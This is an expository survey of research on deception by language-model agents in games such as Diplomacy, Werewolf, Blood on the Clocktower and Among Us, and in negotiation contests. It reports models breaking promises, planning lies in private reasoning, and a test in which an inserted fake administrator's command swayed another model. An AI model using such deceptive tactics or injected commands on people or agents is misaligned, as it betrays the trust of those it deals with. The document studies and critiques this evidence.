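*AI Deception* is right that Cicero broke commitments, but people broke them more often. The counts are rough because the software used to detect broken commitments missed 29% of them, and only about half of the cases it flagged were real. It also checked only specific moves, so it didn't flag a human playing Italy who accepted an alliance with Cicero's Turkey and then betrayed it. The human rates may therefore be too low.

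Human players were poor at identifying lies. They marked 14% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7% of messages from other people. Among the messages between people, recipients marked 162 as lies and senders admitted that 45 were lies, but only five messages were in both groups. People deliberately lied in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2.0% of their messages to one another.

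### Tactics more than talk

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally strong. Cicero's lead over human players was largest among those playing Austria, with Cicero finishing with an average of 7.9 centers and people with 1.0.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats to find out how much its messages contributed. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary English, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games. Copies that sent messages about game actions did best, but they gained only 0.2 more centers than those that sent random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with a gain of 2.8 centers from playing France instead of Russia.

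Games between copies of one program may understate the value of talking, because the copies would probably make similar plans without it. But Cicero was also less persuasive than people in the mixed games, where people adopted 21% of the suggestions they got from other people and 11% of Cicero's.

Messages seem to matter when people play Diplomacy against one another. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages from a large set of online games. Players who discussed moves, gave reasons or built rapport tended to gain more supply centers. This may be partly because players in strong positions have more to discuss, but eventual winners used more of these tactics than losers even when they held the same number of centers. Cicero seems to have won mainly through better moves, so its victories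 are weak evidence that it was good at deceiving people.

### AI Diplomacy and its paper

In June 2025 the media and software company Every launched AI Diplomacy, in which general-purpose language models play the board game Diplomacy against one another, and invited the public to watch on the streaming site Twitch. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, seven of which play at a time. Each model can send up to five messages per negotiation phase.

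The launch material contrasted the models sharply. In Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, the makers describe OpenAI's o3 as a "master manipulator" that lied its way to victory, and say Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". According to Every, the most successful models had learned to lie and betray. Its newsletter, reposted by ElevenReader, described dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours and false alliances that o3 kept up for dozens of turns. Lacort and Alfaro reported in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play a Strategy Game* that each model had developed a unique personality.

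A paper on the same harness appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tested the models under more controlled conditions than the stream. The model under test always played France, against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. Each model played 20 games, which ended in 1925 at the latest. The score was

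last year survived + supply centers + years left if the model won early.

The published scores imply that years count from 1900. A model that reaches 1925 with 16 centers scores 25 + 16 = 41, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centers scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

o3 came first with 41.2 ± 3.1, just ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 with 40.6 ± 3.7. Llama 3.3 70B, in sixth place, scored 38.1 ± 2.5. Results varied so much from game to game that 20 games cannot show which of the top six was best.

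A model's apparent aggression depends partly on the wording of its prompt. Duffy and colleagues used their plainest prompts for the ranking, although even these told each power to "expand aggressively". They also tested three increasingly forceful versions, the last of which told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of hold orders by Mistral-Small, another small model, fell from 59% with the plainest prompts to 24% with the most forceful version. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from winning three games out of ten to winning nine.

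### How the paper counted betrayals

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises that four models made while playing France, over eight games each. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-4o identified promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. Another compared the promises with France's next orders to judge whether France had kept them.

| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
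|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense (such as not attacking) | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| Neutrality | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Joint attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| Support for another unit | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |
| **All promises** | **35%** | **about 44%** | **about 46%** | **51%** |

The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are averages of the four rates, weighted by how often each model made each type of promise.

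These rates are much higher than Cicero's 0.8%, but the two studies used different denominators. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided broken commitments by all messages, most of which contained no promise, while Duffy and colleagues divided them by promises. Duffy and colleagues also defined promises broadly. They told the GPT-4o judge to include implicit agreements that begin with "Let's" or "We should", so a passing suggestion could count as a promise and then as a betrayal.

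They interpret the pattern across types of promise as a sign that models understand the strategic consequences, since the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can usually keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write a correct order. The harness lists the orders for supporting the model's own units, but the model has to work out how to support other powers' units. Across the benchmark, the game rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, and support orders were often invalid. Mistral-Small, which held its units more than half the time under the original prompts, would break many promises of joint attacks by staying put.

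Broken promises of defense and neutrality are better evidence of betrayal, because a model usually has to act to break them. Kimi-K2 broke these promises about two and a half to three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences in the types of promises the two models made explain little of the gap between their overall rates. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

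The judge's reliability is uncertain. Three GPT-4o judges agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages, but the reported chance-corrected score of 0.5 implies they would have agreed on about 68% by chance. All three were the same model at different randomness settings, so this tests GPT-4o's consistency, not its accuracy. Li and colleagues ran a better check on their own judges by comparing them with human experts. Agreement was moderate on average. It was high for apologies and compliments but lower for statements about planned moves, which are the closest to promises.

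The paper's most vivid betrayal began in the fall of 1906, when Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened war on Italy, played by Devstral-Small, unless it withdrew two armies. In return, France offered to move an army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarized zone. Italy complied. In the spring of 1908, France used the army in Tuscany to attack Rome, and wrote in its private diary that the army was well placed to threaten Italy.

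The diary rules out a misread map or a mistyped order. France broke an understanding, but it is not proven to have lied, because the diary does not show that it was already planning the attack in 1906. The judge would probably have counted the promise as kept, because the army did go to Tuscany and the judge checked only the orders that immediately followed the messages.

The harness records most of the information needed for a better count of betrayals. After negotiations, each model writes a summary of the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. It also writes reasons for its orders. The judge could not use either record because its instructions included only the promises and the later actions. Duffy and colleagues have published their game data, so other researchers could count the betrayals again, excluding rejected orders and separating planned betrayals from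 changes of mind.

### What the data say about the popular claims

The paper's results do not show that the best models won by betraying others. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises of the four models but scored 39.5, almost as much as Kimi-K2, which broke the most. Mistral-Small broke nearly half of its promises and scored only 31.1.

Neither o3 nor any Claude model was among the four, so the paper gives no betrayal rate for the stream's two best-known players. It does contain some indirect evidence about o3. Other powers kept rating their relationship with o3 favorably even as its army grew. In one game, o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople from Kimi-K2's Turkey in exchange for a ceasefire, took the city, and moved on to Ankara the next turn. This fits the makers' description, but it is a single case.

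If manipulation were o3's main strength, it should do worse when it can't send messages. Duffy and colleagues reran the benchmark for o3 and Kimi-K2 without negotiation, and o3's lead grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suggest that o3's alliances had been holding it back. Their significance tests imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for the change in the lead, which is larger than the change. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether negotiation helped or hurt o3.

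The evidence about Claude is more limited. Most models increasingly rated the other powers as enemies as they gained territory, but Claude Opus 4 was the exception. This is consistent with the account of Claude as a peaceable player, but the ratings don't show whether it kept its promises. To show that Claude was unwilling to betray, researchers would need cases in which it identified a profitable betrayal in its reasoning and chose not to carry it out.

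A separate experiment tested whether models can deceive when told to. Duffy and colleagues made every other power Turkey's enemy and instructed the model playing Turkey to win them over by a given method. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lying got Mistral-Small to soften its view of Turkey in 11% of cases. A fake administrator's command, which the model playing Turkey could insert into its messages, worked in 31%. This is evidence only of what models can do when instructed, and it comes from tests against one small model.

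### Promises in simpler games

Other experiments from 2026, outside Diplomacy, also compare what models announce with what they do. In Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), language models in a simulated nuclear crisis publicly signaled their intentions and could then act differently. They attempted both deception and intimidation.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests groups of three to five agents in six simple games. It runs each scenario five times and takes the majority decision to reduce the effect of random slips. It classifies lies by their consequences. A "selfish" lie raises the agent's payoff and makes the group worse off, while a "win-win" lie raises the agent's payoff without hurting the group. The paper concludes that leading models readily break public promises out of self-interest. Lies are much harder to classify this way in Diplomacy, where the value of breaking a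 promise may not become clear until several turns later.

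## Social deduction contests and the evidence on deception

In a social deduction game such as Werewolf, a few players (the werewolves) know one another's identities and hide among a larger group that is trying to find them. A werewolf who tells the truth loses, unlike a Diplomacy player, who can do well while keeping most of its promises. Lies are also easier to identify than in Diplomacy, where a researcher has to reconstruct the agent's plans. The rules of a social deduction game assign every role, so a researcher can recognize a false claim about a role as a lie.

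### The games and their history

In Werewolf, the werewolves remove a player each night, and the whole group votes out a suspect each day. The werewolves know each other, while the villagers know only their own roles. The villagers win by eliminating every werewolf, and the werewolves usually win once there are as many of them as villagers. The Seer, who learns one player's role each night, can help the village by revealing that role but then becomes the werewolves' obvious next target.

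The other games in this section vary the same plan.

| Game | Hidden minority | Majority | Where the majority gets evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | Werewolves | Villagers | Debate, votes and the Seer |
| Secret Mafia | Mafia | Villagers | Debate, votes and a detective |
| Among Us | Impostors | Crewmates | Debate, votes and what players see as they move around a map |
| Blood on the Clocktower | Evil team, led by the Demon | Good team | Debate, votes and many special roles, some of which receive false information |

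Programs have played Werewolf in contests since the mid-2010s, when researchers in Japan started the AIWolf competitions. Many entrants exchanged statements in a fixed formal language, as the early Diplomacy bots did. Language models made open conversation possible. In *Werewolf Arena* (2024), by Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen of Google, models bid for the next turn to speak, so they had to judge when to talk as well as what to say.

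### Separating deceivers from detectors

A model's win rate as a werewolf depends on its own skill, the villagers it faces and how far the rules favor werewolves. The rules alone can matter a great deal. Secret Mafia, which *MINDGAMES* describes, has six players, two of them mafia, and opens with a night killing. Suppose the special roles have no effect and every vote eliminates a player at random. After the first night, two mafia and three villagers remain. If the vote hits a villager, the mafia have reached equal numbers and win. If it hits a mafia member, another night killing leaves one mafia member and two villagers, and the next vote decides the game. The villagers therefore win with probability

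2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15, or about 13%.

With random voting, the mafia win 87% of games without having to deceive anyone. One team raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. The mafia result is weak evidence of skill at deception because random voting would produce nearly the same rate. The villager result is more informative, since the agent started close to the 13% expected by chance and ended far above it.

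Contests reduce this problem by having models swap sides. Each match on Clocktower Radio, a public leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, has two games. According to its *How It Works*, the models switch teams for the second game but the roles stay the same. The leaderboard's top two models have almost equal ratings but quite different records.

| Model | Rating | Matches | Win rate as good | Win rate as evil |
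|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 34 | 76% | 74% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 26 | 88% | 58% |

Clocktower Radio's figures suggest that MiMo is better at finding liars than at lying, while Kimi is about equally good at both. MiMo's win rates in the two roles differ by 30 percentage points and Kimi's by 2. But the samples are small, and the standard error of this contrast between the models is about 16 points, so luck could still explain it.

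Even when two models swap sides, a single pairing cannot show whether the werewolves lied well or the villagers were gullible. A round robin helps because each model's werewolves play against villagers from several models. Many contests also fill a whole team with copies of one model, so that a good liar does not lose because of another model's blunder. However, copies may coordinate more easily than different models would.

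### Two Werewolf leaderboards

The AI company Foaster ran a round robin of this kind in 2025 with seven models and ten matches per pair, or 210 games. Each game had two werewolves and four villagers, including a Seer and a Witch, who could save one victim and poison one player. The players first elected a mayor to break tied votes. Foaster added the election because the first day of Werewolf otherwise gives players little to discuss, a weakness *Werewolf Arena* had also noted. Each day's debate had three rounds, and a player could speak once per round after declaring whether it would attack, defend or analyze.

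Every model received separate Elo ratings as a werewolf and as a villager. GPT-5 had the highest werewolf rating, at 1508. Among the models that Foaster profiles, which include later additions, Grok 4 Fast is next at 1242, and six others are between 1103 and 1172. Werewolves never play each other, so these ratings compare how models do against the same villagers. If Grok 4 Fast won half its games against some village, GPT-5 should win about 82% against the same village.

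GPT-5's lead is probably too large to be luck, but the order of the six lower models means little. Each model played about 30 games as the werewolves in the original round robin, so its win rate has a standard error of around 9 percentage points. The six models' ratings range from 1103 to 1172, which corresponds to a difference in win rate of only about 10 percentage points.

Foaster also recorded each agent's private thoughts alongside its public messages, so some of the lies are unusually easy to document. In one game, Kimi-K2 played a werewolf named Hugo. After a night in which nobody died, Hugo asked why the werewolves had chosen Alice. Alice pointed out that only the werewolves and the Witch could know she had been the target. Hugo then claimed to be the Witch and to have saved her. In its private reasoning, Kimi-K2 called the claim its only way to survive and predicted that the real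 Witch might stay silent to avoid exposure. The claim delayed Hugo's elimination, but the real Witch eventually poisoned him.

The episode shows both a planned lie and a failure to hide information. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same mistake in another game, when it said the Witch had saved Diana as if everyone knew it. The villagers, all played by GPT-5, noticed at once and voted Gemini out. To pass as a villager, a werewolf has to keep track of what a villager would know, which is a different skill from inventing a cover story.

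Other successful deceptions depended on which models were being deceived. When the Seer identified a werewolf played by Grok 4, the werewolf claimed to be the real Seer and said its accuser was the werewolf. The other werewolf backed it up, and the one remaining villager believed them. That village was made up of copies of GPT-OSS, which had finished last in the first round robin. Against a village of Qwen3 models, Grok 4's two werewolves gave themselves away by defending each other too consistently.

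Werewolves could sometimes mislead the village without making a false claim. On the first day of one game, the Seer correctly accused Grok 4 Fast, which was playing a werewolf and had just become mayor. Grok 4 Fast called the accusation rushed and divisive, and the village eliminated the Seer. Most of this was equivocation, since "rushed" is too vague to be true or false. Some werewolves also voted against a doomed partner to look like villagers, which is closer to a bluff than a lie because a vote is not an assertion.

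Foaster's descriptions of the models' personalities are weaker evidence than these transcripts. Foaster uses the same sentence for Grok 4 and GPT-5 mini, calling each an "assertive and combative" enforcer who chases momentum. The two models' private thoughts and records differ, so the sentence is unlikely to describe both accurately.

Kaggle's Werewolf leaderboard followed in February 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in the first two places. Kelly credits them with spotting contradictions between what players said and how they voted, then using these to persuade teammates, which is mainly skill at detection. Kaggle's models play both sides, but the leaderboard gives each model only one equilibrium rating and an average cost per game, so readers cannot tell whether a model gained its place by lying well or by catching liars. Separate ratings for each side would show this and would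 also suit Google's stated aim of testing both skills.

### A conspiracy in Blood on the Clocktower

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, which ranked models on 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated game. In each game, copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. Building the harness and playing the games cost about $20,000 in model fees.

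OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came first. It finished about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Under the Elo formula, a gap that size corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 92% in games between the two, though their ratings also depend on games against other opponents. Patel takes the gap as evidence that models have improved at long-term coherence, coordination and strategy.

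One of the schemes Patel describes took place in a game where GPT-6 Astra agents played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 agents played the good team. It involved three special roles. The *Investigator*, a good player, receives information about who might be evil. The *Undertaker*, also good, learns the true role of a player the others have executed. The *Baron* is an evil player whose power still helps the evil team after the Baron dies. Harper was the Demon, and Alex was the Baron.

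1. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him. He described himself as "expendable" and noted that an Undertaker could later confirm his role.
2. Harper publicly claimed to be the Investigator and accused Alex of being evil.
3. The good players believed Harper and executed Alex.
4. The real Undertaker learned that Alex had been the Baron and announced it. To the good team, this seemed to prove that Harper was the Investigator.
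5. Harper became the most trusted player and went on killing good players at night until the evil team won.

Harper lied about being the Investigator, but the accusation against Alex was true, and so was the Undertaker's report. The scheme worked because these true statements made the lie believable. The Undertaker had confirmed Alex's role but not how Harper knew it. Harper knew it because the Demon knows who its teammates are.

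A short calculation shows how much trust Harper deserved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the good players initially think Harper is equally likely to be the Investigator or the Demon. A real Investigator's accusation would always prove correct, while a Demon making the same claim would accuse its own teammate a quarter of the time. After the Undertaker's report, the chance that Harper is the Investigator should be

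0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%.

This justifies trusting Harper more while continuing to watch. The good team would have needed to consider how often an evil team sacrifices one of its own members.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. The good players were about to execute the Demon, and an evil player knew that she would secretly take over the role if he died. She also knew that the good team would lose immediately if it executed a good player called the Saint. She publicly supported executing the Demon and added that if the game continued afterward, the Saint must be lying and should be executed next. The Saint accepted this condition. The evil player had already noted in her private reasoning that the others would have no way of knowing she had become the Demon, so the offer was a planned deception presented as a fair test.

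These examples show sophisticated deception, but they don't show that lying ability produced the ranking. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost level when playing evil. OpenAI's advantage came from playing good, where its models were more skeptical of isolated evidence. Blanco also reports a 580-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's own GPT-5.4, released in March, which is equivalent to a 97% win rate. The comparison between companies does not show how much of either gap came from playing good or evil, but it is a reason not to read the overall table as a ranking of lying ability.

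Ratings from games between models also don't measure how well any of them would deceive people. An evil team that fools Claude Opus 4.6 nearly every time might do much worse against experienced human players, who know common tricks such as a Demon sacrificing a teammate.

### Equivocation in Among Us

The most systematic count of deceptive statements comes from games played by a much weaker model, Meta's Llama 3.2. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us with Llama 3.2 in every seat. Crewmates complete tasks around a map while impostors try to kill them unseen. When a player finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and vote on whether to eject someone. The study included 100 games in each of 11 set-ups, with four to eight players and varying numbers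 of impostors.

They used Google's Gemini to sort deceptive statements into types.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Vague or noncommittal wording that misleads | A player says it was near a room but did not really see what happened | 91.2% |
| Falsification | A statement the speaker knows is false | An impostor claims to have been in a different room from the one where it killed someone | 2.2% |
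| Concealment | Leaving out a relevant fact | A player says it finished its tasks but omits a killing nearby | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | Missing or unintelligible text | A truncated reply | 6.0% |

Falsification corresponds to lying as defined earlier. The impostors rarely told outright lies, even though their need to escape detection gave them a clear reason to. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training models to be truthful and helpful discourages outright lies but leaves vague answers as a safe alternative.

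The deception brought little measurable benefit. The mix of statement types did not differ significantly between won and lost games (p = 0.22). In a regression that predicted wins from the number of statements of each type, equivocation had an odds ratio of 1.00, so an extra equivocal statement did not change the predicted odds of winning. The number of impostors mattered far more. Impostors won most games, and crews did better when their discussions led to ejections, but not when they just talked more.

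Milkowski and Weninger also report that deception increased under social pressure, citing a correlation of about 0.57 between the number of ejections in a game and the amount of equivocation. A simpler explanation may be that games with more ejections have more meetings, so players have more opportunities to speak. To test for an effect of pressure, researchers would need to compare the share of a player's statements that are equivocal before and after that player comes under suspicion.

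The labels are fairly consistent, but they may not distinguish deception from confusion. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 73% of the time. However, the study also reports types of deception for crewmates, who have no secret to protect. A confused crewmate and an evasive impostor can both say that they did not see much. Since the software logs every player's position, a researcher could find lies by checking claims about location against the logs instead of relying on a judge's impression.

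The result may not apply to newer models. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, and about 98% of its statements were suggestions or instructions, such as proposing where to go next, so it had few occasions to lie about what it saw. The leading models in Foaster's and Patel's games made bold false claims about their roles, but those games reward such claims more than Among Us does. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the game.

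### The MindGames audit

The MindGames contest at NeurIPS 2025 shows how invalid moves can distort a social deduction ranking. In the contest, 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games. It included Secret Mafia, the three-player prisoner's dilemma, Colonel Blotto (in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields) and Codenames (in which one player gives a teammate one-word clues to words on a board). Teams could revise their agents during an open ladder, but not during the final stage of 4,264 games.

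Ratings came from TrueSkill, which resembles Elo but also tracks the uncertainty of each rating and handles games with more than two players. One division allowed only open models with fewer than nine billion parameters, and the other had no size limit. In *MINDGAMES*, the organizers reviewed the logs to find out what the rankings had measured.

| Game | Final-stage games | Games with an error | Treatment of invalid actions |
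|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | The software substitutes cooperation |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | One retry, then the player forfeits |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | An illegal clue ends the game |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | Some errors corrected; a repeated invalid move is fatal |

Errors occurred in 444 Secret Mafia games, half of the total. In 399 of them an agent made an invalid move, and in 45 an agent tried to protect a player who had already been eliminated. The organizers attribute both kinds of error to agents losing track of the state of the game. The error rate had been 77.9% during the open ladder, so teams had improved their agents considerably.

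The figures are more extreme for the agents at the top of the small-model division.

| Agent's team | Games | Games with its own error | Games with another player's error | Games it forfeited | Games an opponent forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming (1st) | 130 | 4 | 129 | 4 | 61 |
| Tungsten (2nd) | 132 | 10 | 131 | 5 | 63 |
| Odyssean (3rd) | 106 | 0 | 105 | 0 | 46 |

Each of these agents played only one error-free game. About half of all Secret Mafia games in the final stage were error-free, so they must have been concentrated elsewhere, perhaps in the other division. The organizers say a small group of agents caused an unusually large number of the errors.

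Most errors did not end the game, but opponents' fatal errors ended 61 of RLGaming's 130 games, or 47%. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. Many therefore ended before players had much chance to deceive anyone or detect deception.

A simplified example shows how this can put the weaker player first. Suppose an agent wins whenever another player forfeits, which happens in 47% of the games that the agent does not forfeit itself. Agent A never forfeits but wins only 40% of the games that reach a normal end. Agent B wins 60% of such games but forfeits a third of all its games, as a low-ranked entry called Phoenix did.

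| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeits | 0% | 33% |
| Wins by another player's forfeit | 47% | 31% |
| Reaches a normal end | 53% | 36% |
| Wins at a normal end | 21% | 21% |
| **Total wins** | **68%** | **53%** |

Agent B is better at Secret Mafia, but Agent A wins more often because it follows the rules reliably. The organizers call this an "error-survival confound" and conclude that the ranking mostly measured how well agents survived others' failures.

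Avoiding errors does not fully explain the rankings, though. Odyssean made no errors but came third, with a rating of 18.4 compared with RLGaming's 27.2. Other factors, possibly including skill at the game, separated the two agents, but the published totals do not show which.

How well agents appeared to do also depended on the choice of score. Some small-model agents had positive TrueSkill ratings even though their wins and losses nearly canceled out. Agents in the unlimited division collected more reward but had lower ratings. That division's winner finished with a rating of 13.9, about half of RLGaming's, but the organizers advise against comparing the divisions directly because their pools of opponents differed.

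They propose two diagnostics for other contests:

- the share of games that contain an error
- the median point at which failed games stop, as a fraction of the normal length.

The organizers recommend reading a game's ranking as a measure of robustness to opponents' failures if errors affect more than roughly 30% of its games and the median failed game stops before halfway. Secret Mafia met both conditions, with errors in 50.3% of games and failed games that typically stopped before 40% of the normal length. Colonel Blotto's error rate was well below the 30% threshold. Codenames exceeded it, but its failures came later in the game, and the organizers treat its ranking as a mixture of strategy and rule-following.

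These diagnostics are easy to compute and would have revealed the problem early, but they are less reliable for confirming that a ranking is sound. The organizers set the thresholds after seeing results from these same four games, and they publish average game lengths, not medians. A contest could also lower its error rate by quietly correcting mistakes, as the prisoner's dilemma software did, without making its ranking more meaningful.

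For future tests, the organizers have released a fixed set of reference opponents. A new agent plays 96 games of Secret Mafia against four of the better small-model entries, which forfeited between 0% and 9% of their games in the final stage. The schedule balances roles and seats, and the results include errors and win rates by role. This setup should reduce wins from forfeits and would let researchers compare an agent's record as mafia with its record as a villager.

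Teams also reported that some mafia agents exposed themselves because their private reasoning appeared in their public messages. They fixed this by having the harness pass on only the public part. Adding a memory-and-deduction layer lowered another agent's win rate from 25% to 16.7%, but the same design reached 45% after its model was trained on games played by a stronger model. An agent can therefore do poorly at deception because its harness reveals its private reasoning, or because its memory layer is used with a model that wasn't trained on the game.

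### Lies that the role requires

Several MindGames teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafia. The organizers attribute this to training on human feedback, which rewards truthful answers. The rare falsifications in Milkowski and Weninger's study fit that explanation, but neither result is enough to confirm it. The teams' remarks are not measurements of how often the models lied, and an agent may avoid a specific lie because it cannot think of a plausible one. A clearer sign of reluctance would be private reasoning in which the model identifies a useful lie, expects it to work and declines to tell it.

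The best evidence that models can deceive comes from games with a record of the agent's plan. Kimi-K2, which falsely claimed to be the Witch, and GPT-6 Astra, which sacrificed the Baron, each described the purpose of the deception before or while carrying it out. These cases show that leading models can invent a lie under pressure, coordinate it with a partner and support it with true information. They are evidence of capability even though the agents were following their roles' instructions.

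Win rates are weaker evidence of how strong that capability is. A werewolf can also win by choosing its victims well or by voting sensibly, and in Secret Mafia the player counts alone favor the hidden side. Researchers could replay the games with the werewolves unable to send messages, as Duffy and colleagues did with negotiation in Diplomacy. The drop in the werewolves' win rate would estimate how much their messages helped, though silence would look suspicious unless the villagers knew the reason.

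Researchers disagree about whether such games reveal anything about the tendency to deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, argue that these games elicit deception better than most other tests, which either use text the model did not write or force it into a persona and make it lie under pressure. In the game, an agent can deceive in many ways, which is an advantage because nobody scripts its statements. But the impostor role still largely determines whether the agent deceives, so the agent mainly chooses how.

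How a model plays a deceptive role may be somewhat informative. Given the same role, Kimi-K2 impersonated the Witch, while Grok 4 Fast attacked its accuser's behavior. If a model consistently equivocated when an outright lie would have worked better, that would be modest evidence that it is reluctant to lie. The pattern would have to hold across prompts and opponents, and researchers would need to rule out lack of skill.

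Players on the good team offer a better test, because their role does not require them to deceive. A Seer or Undertaker may want to hide its power from the evil team, either by staying silent or by falsely claiming another role. Both options can serve the team, so the choice between them comes closer to measuring a disposition to deceive. According to Blanco, Patel has published 538 games with every player's full reasoning, which would allow researchers to count how often good players make false claims.

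## Negotiation contests and other games with shared interests

A buyer and a seller can both be better off with a deal than without one, unlike a werewolf and a villager, who cannot both win. A negotiation contest therefore tests both how much an agent gets for itself and whether it can find an agreement that suits both sides. These aims conflict because an agent that holds out for more risks getting no deal.

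### How a bargaining game is scored

Many contests use a version of the same game. Two players divide a pool of items, and each has a private valuation, a list of what each item is worth to that player. They take turns making offers until one accepts or time runs out. If they agree, each player scores the value of the items received. If they don't, both usually score zero. In Softmax's *Negotiation Games*, a public league for AI agents, the pool is worth 10 points to each player, but the players value individual items differently. Some division is therefore almost always better for both than an even split.

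Suppose the pool is two books and two hats. Each book is worth 4 points to player A and each hat 1 point, while the reverse is true for player B.

| Division | A's points | B's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One book and one hat each | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both books to A, both hats to B | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Both books and a hat to A, one hat to B | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Now suppose A plays many games against opponents with B's valuation. A tough A insists on the third division, and half of the opponents accept. A flexible A proposes the second, and nine in ten accept. (These acceptance rates are invented.)

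| | Tough A | Flexible A |
|---|---|---|
| A's points per deal | 9 | 8 |
| Games that end in a deal | 50% | 90% |
| A's points per game | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Joint points per game | 6.5 | 14.4 |

The tough bargainer does better in every deal it closes but worse overall. It would do better overall only if more than 80% of opponents gave in.

The players can't see the table, so the 8–8 division isn't obvious to them. Each also has a reason to hide its valuation. If B believed that A loved hats, A could present giving them up as a sacrifice and ask for something in return. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem. Roughly, it states that when valuations are private, no set of bargaining rules can both make honesty each player's best policy and guarantee that the players capture every possible gain.

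### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

Researchers have run the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) every year since 2010. For most of that time, the entrants were conventional programs that exchanged only offers. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the standard format, in which programs negotiate over several issues, each with a fixed list of options. Each program has a private formula that gives the value of every possible agreement. The programs meet in a round robin, with a deadline for each negotiation. Organizers have ranked them by the average value they obtained for themselves, and the paper also lists the sum of both sides' values as a measure of joint gain.

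Researchers sorted the early entrants by how they responded to an opponent. Competitors hardly give way, conceders give way whatever the opponent does, and matchers concede about as much as the opponent has. According to *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (2016), IAMCrazyHaggler was the most competitive program of 2010, but Agent K won. Nice Tit-for-Tat, a matcher that entered in 2011, copied the idea of the prisoner's dilemma program, but it first had to estimate the opponent's preferences, because a concession only counts if the opponent values it.

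Successful entries have mostly been simple. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) notes that most of them, including the winners, follow hand-coded rules. One influential strategy, MiCRO, first offers the agreement worth most to it, then works down its list, moving to the next agreement only when the opponent has also made a new offer. It has no model of the opponent's preferences. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a more adaptive entrant from 2022, which classified its opponent's tactics with two statistics and adjusted its offers accordingly.

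The same pattern held in 2025 in ANAC's supply-chain league, where agents conduct many negotiations at once in a volatile market. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) reports that cautious rules for containing costs often beat elaborate models of the opponent. But these results come from programs written for a known format and provide little evidence of how a general-purpose language model would bargain in ordinary language.

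### A league that pays for deception

In 2026 ANAC made deception part of the score in its two-player league. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) explains the idea with two people dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart has the opposite preferences. If both are open about this, Anna may get the cherries, Bart the bananas, and each of them half the apples. But if Anna convinces Bart that she loves bananas too, she can "give up" the bananas in return for all the apples as well as the cherries, and Bart will believe he has won the best fruit from a rival.

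Each program in the league estimates its opponent's preferences during the negotiation. Its score then has two parts. The first is its gain from the deal, on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible agreement). The second is a share of one extra point:

A's share = τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B)),

where τ(A) measures how well A's estimate of B's preferences matches the truth, from 0 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one, and τ(B) does the same for B's estimate of A. If A's accuracy is 0.8 and B's is 0.4, A gets two thirds of the point and B gets one third. The extra point is worth as much as the best possible deal.

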